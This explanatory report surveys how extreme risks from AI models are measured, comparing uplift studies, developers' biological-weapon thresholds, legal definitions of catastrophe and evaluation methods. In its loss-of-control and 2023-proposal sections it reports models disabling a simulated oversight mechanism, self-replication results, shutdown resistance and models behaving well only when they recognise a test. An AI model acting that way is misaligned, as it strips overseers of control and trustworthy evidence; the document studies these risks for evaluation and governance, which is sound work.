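# Standardised metrics for extreme risks from AI models

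## What is an extreme risk from an AI model, and what would measuring it involve?

An extreme risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the possibility that the model causes, or helps people cause, very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Many authors call this "catastrophic risk". The models in question are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text, program computers or work through scientific problems. Developers, outside testers and some governments test these models for signs of extreme risk, usually before release, but they have no common procedure for the tests and no common unit for the results.

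Definitions also differ on how much harm counts as "very large". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets the scale at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also includes severe disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe. The two death tolls differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, and company policies and laws use still other figures.

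Most testing concerns chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In chemistry and biology, the worry is that a model could supply expertise to people who lack it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Models can aid cyberattacks by finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without a human attacker.

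This list is incomplete. Chin also examines gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend heavily on wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them.

### From capability to harm

Safety engineers treat risk as the probability of a harm taken together with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) carries this definition over to AI. It also draws on the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, the likelihood of that scenario and its consequences. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, reduces all this to one number, the expected magnitude of harm. In its simplest form:

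expected harm = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability × severity)

Expressing a risk as a single number, such as expected deaths per year, makes comparison easy but leaves out how severe the harm could be. Ten deaths every year and a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of 100,000 deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year, but only the second is an extreme risk. Kaplan and Garrick's description suits extreme risks better because it includes both the scenario and the size of the harm.

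Testers mostly observe quantities that come earlier in the causal chain than likelihood or severity, neither of which a test of a model shows directly. Public discussion often conflates these quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | What the model can do, or help someone do, that could lead to extreme harm | Score on laboratory troubleshooting questions |
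| Propensity | How likely the model is to behave harmfully without instructions to do so | How often it disables monitoring in a staged task |
| Safeguard strength | How well refusal training, filters and access limits stop people from using the capability | Share of harmful requests that get through |
| Exposure | Who uses the model, how many people do, and with what tools and permissions | Usage records and access rules |
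| Likelihood | Probability that a given harm occurs within a given period | Estimate from a model of the whole scenario |
| Severity | Size of the harm if it occurs | Deaths, injuries, financial loss |

In deliberate misuse, someone with harmful intent gains access to a capable model, the safeguards fail, the model's help makes the attempt more likely to succeed, and a successful attempt causes damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes each type of cyberattack by the number of actors who would attempt it, the frequency of attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack causes. If frequency means attempts per actor per year, multiplying the four numbers gives the expected harm per year.

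Suppose that 100 groups each attempt one attack a year, that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year. Now suppose that a new model doubles the chance of success for anyone who gets its help. With no safeguards, the expected loss rises to $100 million. If safeguards keep 90 of the 100 groups from getting that help, it rises only to $55 million. A capability test would return the same score in both cases. The model might also draw in groups that would otherwise never have tried, and a test of the model alone would not measure that either.

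In a loss-of-control scenario, the threat comes from the model itself rather than from a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario: the model has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Evidence for one condition is easy to mistake for evidence for another. In one laboratory experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. This is good evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would do the same under ordinary instructions.

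*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that capability assessments cannot express risk on their own. It also finds little guidance on how to feed test results into a model of the whole chain, so even a careful tester may have no accepted way to turn a score into an estimate of risk.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that explains what people can already find in any library adds little. In the invented example above, the marginal risk is $50 million a year without safeguards and $5 million with them.

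*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to analyse the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, gathers evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not by themselves establish an added risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that they were wrong. Their own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software weaknesses and a considerable one for digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk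 Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, some with only ordinary internet access and others with language models. Accuracy was about 5% in the first group and over 17% in the second, a gain of about twelve percentage points, or more than a tripling. The study's headline figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. All three figures describe the same result, but a reader who saw them separately might take them for different findings.

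Such tasks are done at a computer, but making a weapon also requires hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial of such work. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute a difference between the groups to the models, but the result applies only to these participants, these tasks and the models of mid-2025.

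How much risk a new model appears to add can depend on the baseline. A model may add a great deal compared with a web search and almost nothing compared with last month's model. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases may add up to a substantial one. This can happen if each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs to be accompanied by a comparison with a fixed baseline, or at least a record of how the baseline has changed.

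### Models, systems and deployment contexts

Results also depend on whether testers examined a model, a system, or a system in a particular deployment context. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and content filters. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. The deployment context covers who can use the system, with what tools and permissions, and under what safeguards and monitoring.

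The same model can run inside a customer-service chatbot and inside an agent that can rent cloud computers and run code on them, but only the agent has much opportunity to copy itself elsewhere. An appendix to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists features of a deployment that affect risk, including the number of users, how many actions the system may take in a row, the tools it can call, how closely the provider monitors its outputs, and whether users can train it further. *CENTRY* concludes that risk depends on more than the model itself.

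A score therefore means little until the tester states which of these it describes. In the eight-week laboratory trial, for example, the researchers used models without active safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This was the right way to measure what the models could contribute, but the results would overstate how much help a novice would get from a version with effective filters.

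### What makes a metric standardised

A metric is a defined quantity with a stated procedure for measuring it and a scale for reporting it. It is standardised when different testers measure the same construct (the underlying property they mean to capture), follow the same procedure and report on the same scale. They must also use a common reference point and state their uncertainty.

Agreeing on what to measure is difficult. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated audits of AI agents, cites work that found 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves. Earlier the same year, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required for access to cloud computing. Both statements can be true if self-replication means only copying files to an available machine in the first, but also includes obtaining the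 machine in the second.

Test procedures vary too. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the score. Results also use different reference points. One may show that a model beats 94% of experts and another that it helps novices do better than they would with a web browser, and neither result can be converted into the other. Even a well-run study can leave wide uncertainty. The odds ratio of 4.16 in the novice study has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and the two ends might well lead to different release decisions.

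The type of scale determines which comparisons between numbers are meaningful. In a running race, finishing places form an ordinal scale. They show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, which might be one second or ten minutes. The clock times at which the runners finish form an interval scale. Differences between clock times are meaningful, so 10:40 to 10:45 is as long as 10:45 to 10:50, but it makes no sense to call one clock time twice another. Time elapsed since the start forms a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so one runner can take twice as long as another.

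Labels such as low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning that they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. Risk managers often arrange these labels in a matrix of likelihood against severity, and some then multiply the level numbers. If each step in likelihood stands for a tenfold increase and each step in severity for a hundredfold one, a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 has 100 times the expected harm of a risk with likelihood 4 and severity 2, yet both score 8. Similarly, a rise from 20% to 30% on a test covers as many questions as a rise from 80% to 90%, but the two rises may not add equal danger.

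### The 2023 proposal

Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations, set out an early version of this testing programme in May 2023. Developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few tested for harm on an extreme scale. One exception was ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves.

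The paper distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to do so. It listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (the model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. For alignment, testers would check whether a model pursues goals of its own, seeks power or resists shutdown. The paper also put resistance to malicious users under alignment, whereas the table above treats it as part of safeguard strength.

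Alignment is probably harder to measure than capability. A capability needs to appear only once for testers to know it exists, whereas good behaviour has to hold across a huge range of situations. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

The paper proposed using test results to inform four kinds of decision: whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to report to outsiders, and how strongly to secure it against theft and misuse. As a rule of thumb for these decisions, it suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Developers can apply this rule before release without guessing how many attackers exist or how often they will try. However,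 the rule cannot rank two models that both qualify, and it doesn't account for what people could already do without either model.

The paper also acknowledged limits to testing. A model might later gain abilities from tools that did not exist when it was tested, or might behave well only because it recognised the test, and developers might trust a reassuring result too much. *ANCHOR* describes dangerous capability evaluations as central to the field by 2026, but objects that the main studies still test isolated capabilities in researcher-designed scenarios.

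The 2023 paper recommended tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, give a quantitative score, so that researchers could see when a capability was approaching a danger threshold. It did not set a score at which any of the nine capabilities becomes dangerous. Later that year, Anthropic and METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC Evals, each published their own criteria.

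## Do developers and laws use the same scale?

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed protections for each. Other developers followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* eventually counted twelve such policies. In these policies, usually called safety frameworks, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Most frameworks cover much the same dangers, but each has its own scale. Lawmakers have come closer to agreement, and their definitions of catastrophe now cluster around 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far below the figures that developers first chose.

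### Five companies on biological weapons

Biological weapons allow the clearest comparison because all the leading developers cover them. The current policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models; Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta treat biological and chemical weapons together, while Google and xAI add radiological and nuclear weapons.

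| Company and level | Threshold | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of catastrophic potential and to deploy it | No fixed tests; a written analysis in a regular risk report | Keep protections at least as strong as today's: filters, vetted access, attack testing, security |
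| Anthropic: novel weapons | The model can replace scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop and deploy a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | As above | Extend the protections to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI: High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Test scores as indicators, then an overall judgement | Safeguards before release, and tighter security |
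| OpenAI: Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help | As above | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google: tracked level | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Early-warning tests and expert analysis | Assess the remaining risk before outside release |
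| Google: critical level | The model helps the same actors enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | As above, with an alert set slightly below the threshold | As above, plus a written safety case; Google also recommends stronger security |
| Meta: High | Release could "substantially contribute" to any of the company's catastrophic scenarios | Tests chosen for each model, attack testing, analysis of scenarios | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
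| Meta: Critical | Further development could contribute in that way, or release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and safeguards cannot contain the risk | As above | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
| xAI | Refers to "risk tiers" without defining them | Benchmarks, attack testing, overall judgement | Release only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

Google's safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Meta's scenarios fall under three outcomes: the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons by skilled groups. Meta rates a model High if it could substantially contribute to any of these outcomes, so an outsider cannot tell from the label whether the danger comes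 from skilled groups or less skilled people.

### Similar labels, different meanings

The word "critical" has three meanings in the table. Google uses it for models that help actors of modest means, which is closest to what OpenAI calls High. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help experts develop new threats or can do the work themselves. Meta's use of the word depends on whether the danger arises during development and whether safeguards can contain it, not on the type of weapon or user. Google could therefore rate a model critical while OpenAI rates it High, even if the two companies agree on what it can do.

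The reference user also varies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta describe people by their skill, whereas Google describes them by their resources. A wealthy group with no trained biologist is closer to OpenAI's novice, but it may have more resources than the user in Google's threshold. A lone virologist with no money has few resources but is not a novice. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses both measures, describing a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates but none of the few hundred leading specialists.

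Companies also set their thresholds at different stages of an attack. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could enable a novice to create a known threat. It reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could enable people with basic training to obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that was excellent at laboratory work but poor at advising on dispersal might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

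Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023, which already included GPT-4. It gives no baseline for known weapons. All the stated baselines are fixed, so a developer cannot avoid a threshold by arguing that each new release is only slightly riskier than the last.

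However, companies can still compare their model with others when they decide whether to release it. Google may consider whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. Anthropic also permits this kind of argument, but if one plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Two companies could each cite the other's model to justify a release that neither would have made alone.

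Companies' risk ratings also differ in whether they account for safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the company's model with rivals on several biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Meta's model scored 51.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, they scored 90.3, 88.7 and 90.1 respectively. Meta placed its model in the "moderate or lower risk" category, while OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since 2025. These ratings are compatible because Meta's describes the model with its safeguards, inside the company's own assistant, while OpenAI's describes capability before safeguards. A buyer who compared only the labels would conclude that Meta's model knew less about dangerous biology, which these scores do not support.

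The meaning of a label can also change from one version of a policy to the next. In an earlier framework, Meta reserved its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promised to stop development if a model reached that level and safeguards could not reduce the risk. The current version widens that level to include models whose further development could substantially contribute to such a scenario, and it allows development to continue if the company finds the risk acceptable.

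In February 2026, Anthropic changed the commitments attached to its thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, some measures that the older policy presented as firm commitments are now only recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses alone, less careful rivals may set the pace.

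### Judgement and test scores

None of the five companies currently defines its biological threshold as a score on a test. OpenAI comes closest to a fixed procedure, which it describes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Before release, the company runs tests with score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. Testers then gather further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, and the company makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". Google sets alerts slightly below its critical levels. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert.

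This use of tests makes labels ambiguous, since testers may have either demonstrated a capability or been unable to rule it out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. The company tightened security, monitored all agentic uses of the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so how much work stops depends on when the company decides that its safeguards are adequate.

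Anthropic's policy once contained more numbers. The first version specified that testers should use 1% of a model's computing budget for elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. It also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale took a model past a threshold. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

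The levels lost much of their role soon afterwards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, arguing that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a serious objection to using ASLs as a measuring scale, because a model might be advanced in biology but harmless in cyberattacks, and a single level would hide the difference. Today Anthropic uses the term "ASL" only for the protections it has in place.

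xAI had a numerical rule too. Its policy of August 2025 allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about weapons. An outsider could at least check a rule of this kind, given the list of queries. But it measured how often the model refused, and a very capable model with good refusal training could pass as easily as a weak one. The xAI framework of June 2026 describes benchmarks and an overall judgement instead, without a figure for biology.

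Numerical thresholds are not necessarily comparable. For AI systems that speed up AI research, one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work. Google asks whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no multiple. If automation tripled the pace against both baselines, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met, but OpenAI's speed criterion would not.

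Anthropic's figure has also been hard to apply. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The second revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even before those revisions, Anthropic wrote that ruling the capability out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

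### How much harm is a catastrophe?

A threshold based on severe harm also needs a definition of severe harm. Google and Meta describe it in words. Anthropic gave figures in its 2023 policy, but in its current policy it refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and deliberately avoids any statutory definition. The laws give figures. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress with figures close to California's. The draft became public in October 2026.

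| Definition | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| METR, one suggested definition | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
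| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In line with California's | In line with California's |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 50 casualties | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |

An attack that killed 200 people or a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under California law, but neither would reach Anthropic's 2023 figure or the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. California's figure also counts injuries, while the figure in OpenAI's governance document mentions only deaths, so a chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured 100 would exceed the first but not the second.

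The definitions also imply different ratios of financial damage to deaths. If each definition's thresholds for deaths and damage represent equally serious events, California's 50 deaths and $1 billion imply $20 million per death. The lowest readings of OpenAI's earlier definition, 1,000 deaths and $100 billion, imply $100 million per death. METR's suggestion, read the same way, implies $1 million. Nobody seems to have intended these ratios, but they affect which dangers count. Financially costly cyberattacks, for example, meet METR's definition much more readily than OpenAI's.

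California's figure applies to a single incident to which a model materially contributes, and only certain kinds of incident count. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people would not reach the figure, despite causing 200 deaths in total. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks but does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act.

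OpenAI now uses two of these definitions at once. For biology, the second tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the definition of High from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and the third tier repeats Critical. Yet the tiers are meant to indicate harm at least 20 times smaller in deaths and 100 times smaller in money than High and Critical are. If OpenAI had calculated the thresholds from the size of the harm, they would presumably differ too. The capability levels look more like descriptions of worrying abilities that experts could agree on than points on a scale of expected damage.

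A law can reasonably apply to smaller harms than a company's most drastic internal rule does, because publishing a framework or reporting an incident is much less burdensome than halting development. Anthropic handles the difference by covering statutory definitions in separate documents, and OpenAI explains that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. As a result, "catastrophic risk" can mean something different in a company's filings than in its safety policy.

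Legal requirements may nonetheless be making the frameworks more alike, at least in vocabulary. xAI (2025) presented its December 2025 framework as compliance with SB 53. Six months later, xAI organised its policy around four risk domains from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance document uses the same four. These shared headings make it easier to find the relevant passage in each policy, but the thresholds under them aren't necessarily equivalent.

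### Grading the frameworks

Even if the scales cannot be converted into one another, outsiders can still assess how good each policy is. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion.

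Under the criteria, a company first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a measurable indicator of danger and a matching indicator of how well its safeguards perform. If the danger indicator passes a set value, the safeguard indicator must pass one too. If it cannot, the company pauses. The company must also use risk modelling to show why that pair of values keeps the risk within its stated limit.

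Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
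| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for a common metric. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic had a similar post. Companies had little to copy from one another in analysis and evaluation, which includes setting tolerances and measurable thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

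Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these grades have limits. They scored what companies had promised in writing, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also substantially revised their frameworks in 2026, so the percentages do not apply to the current texts.

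The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and an expert panel gave letter grades to seven companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. One indicator covered tests for dangerous capabilities, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

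A company earns a good mark on that indicator by looking for the danger and reporting on it, and the mark would be much the same whatever the tests found. Cohere's score of 8% from SaferAI is not evidence that its models are more dangerous than Anthropic's, which are among the most capable in the world. The grades measure company practice, which helps an investor or regulator decide which companies to trust, but they do not measure the risk from a particular model.

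### Is it too early for one scale?

Developers defend flexibility mainly on scientific grounds. When Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024, it argued that such tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Meta chose to define catastrophic outcomes because it expects these to stay stable while model capabilities change. The argument for flexibility has some merit. A threshold tied to a score on a 2023 biology quiz would by now distinguish between almost no leading models, and a company bound to it would have learned little from further testing.

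A mistaken standard could also do more damage than a mistaken company policy, because developers who all used the same flawed test would miss the same danger. Using different methods gives some protection against that, provided companies publish enough for others to learn from the differences.

People outside the companies, such as a hospital choosing between two models or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, cannot rank "High", "critical capability level" and "moderate or lower". Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments also make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a company that makes few precise commitments runs less risk of being fined. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It warns that developers may have very different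 ideas of a good risk assessment, and it favours having outside bodies judge these assessments.

The argument for flexibility is much stronger for the tests themselves than for the definitions around them. Companies could agree on a reference user, a baseline year, which stages of an attack count, and whether a label describes a model before or after safeguards, and each could still change its tests every month. Their disagreements could then at least be about the same question. OpenAI already credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and both companies ask whether a harm is plausible, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

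## Why do two tests of the same danger give results that cannot be compared?

Even if every company defined its risk levels in the same way, two testers could examine the same model and report different scores. Suppose both want to know whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. Each tester chooses the tasks, the prompt, the tools, the version of the model, how many attempts and how much computing to allow, and how to mark the results. Any of these choices can change the score, and readers cannot see them from a percentage alone.

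### Choosing the tasks

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which a tester hides a string of text in a computer system and the model has to exploit a weakness to find it. Testers can easily tell whether the model succeeded, but interpreting that success is harder. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, in this case skill at attacking computers rather than, say, memory of solutions posted online. It has external validity if its results hold outside the test. A set of tasks may measure hacking skill accurately and still be a poor guide to how an attack would go against a company whose staff notice the intruder and respond.

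Testers can also approach the same danger in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common approaches, using biological weapons as an example. A developer can compare a new model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model it already considers safe. It can test one step that experts regard as an obstacle, such as whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. Or it can run an uplift study in which novices simulate a long sequence of steps in an attack.

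Nobody can convert one kind of result into another. Each test can also fail: the comparison with an older model if that model was never safe, the obstacle test if the experts chose the wrong obstacle, and the simulation if it is unrealistic or has too few participants.

Researchers often do little to establish that a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, a property called construct validity. That figure is generous because it includes papers that offered only an argument that their design came closer to what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which bears on whether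 results hold outside the test. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, published up to 2024, so tests for extreme risks may be better or worse.

Another way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often produced only weakly related rankings. Benchmarks with the same answer format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. One widely reported test of bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias.

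Two researchers may define "safety" differently and each measure their own version well, so weak agreement between their benchmarks doesn't show that either is at fault. But someone who relies on a benchmark's name to choose a model could pick a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

### Running the test

After choosing the tasks, a tester needs a harness, the software that passes information to the model, runs the commands it writes and keeps a record of earlier steps. The harness can greatly affect the score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests reasoning rather than dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's own harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every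 move and deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3%.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester could publish either number. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try thousands of computers and ignore the failures, while the 20% figure is more relevant to an attacker whose first mistake will alert the defenders.

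Results also depend on whether the model gets feedback between attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit repeated answers on five benchmarks, and scores rose on all five, by between 6 and 17 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated answers added about 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and nine when it did not. A hacker usually learns quickly whether a break-in has worked, while someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may wait weeks to find out.

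Testers also limit how much computing a model may use, usually by counting tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the effect of this limit on its cyber tasks. It expressed the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the leading models from about two hours to about 14 hours. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

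Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget, so a limit can hide progress between generations. In AISI's data for models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that a budget hundreds of times the usual size raised scores by only about 0.3 points.

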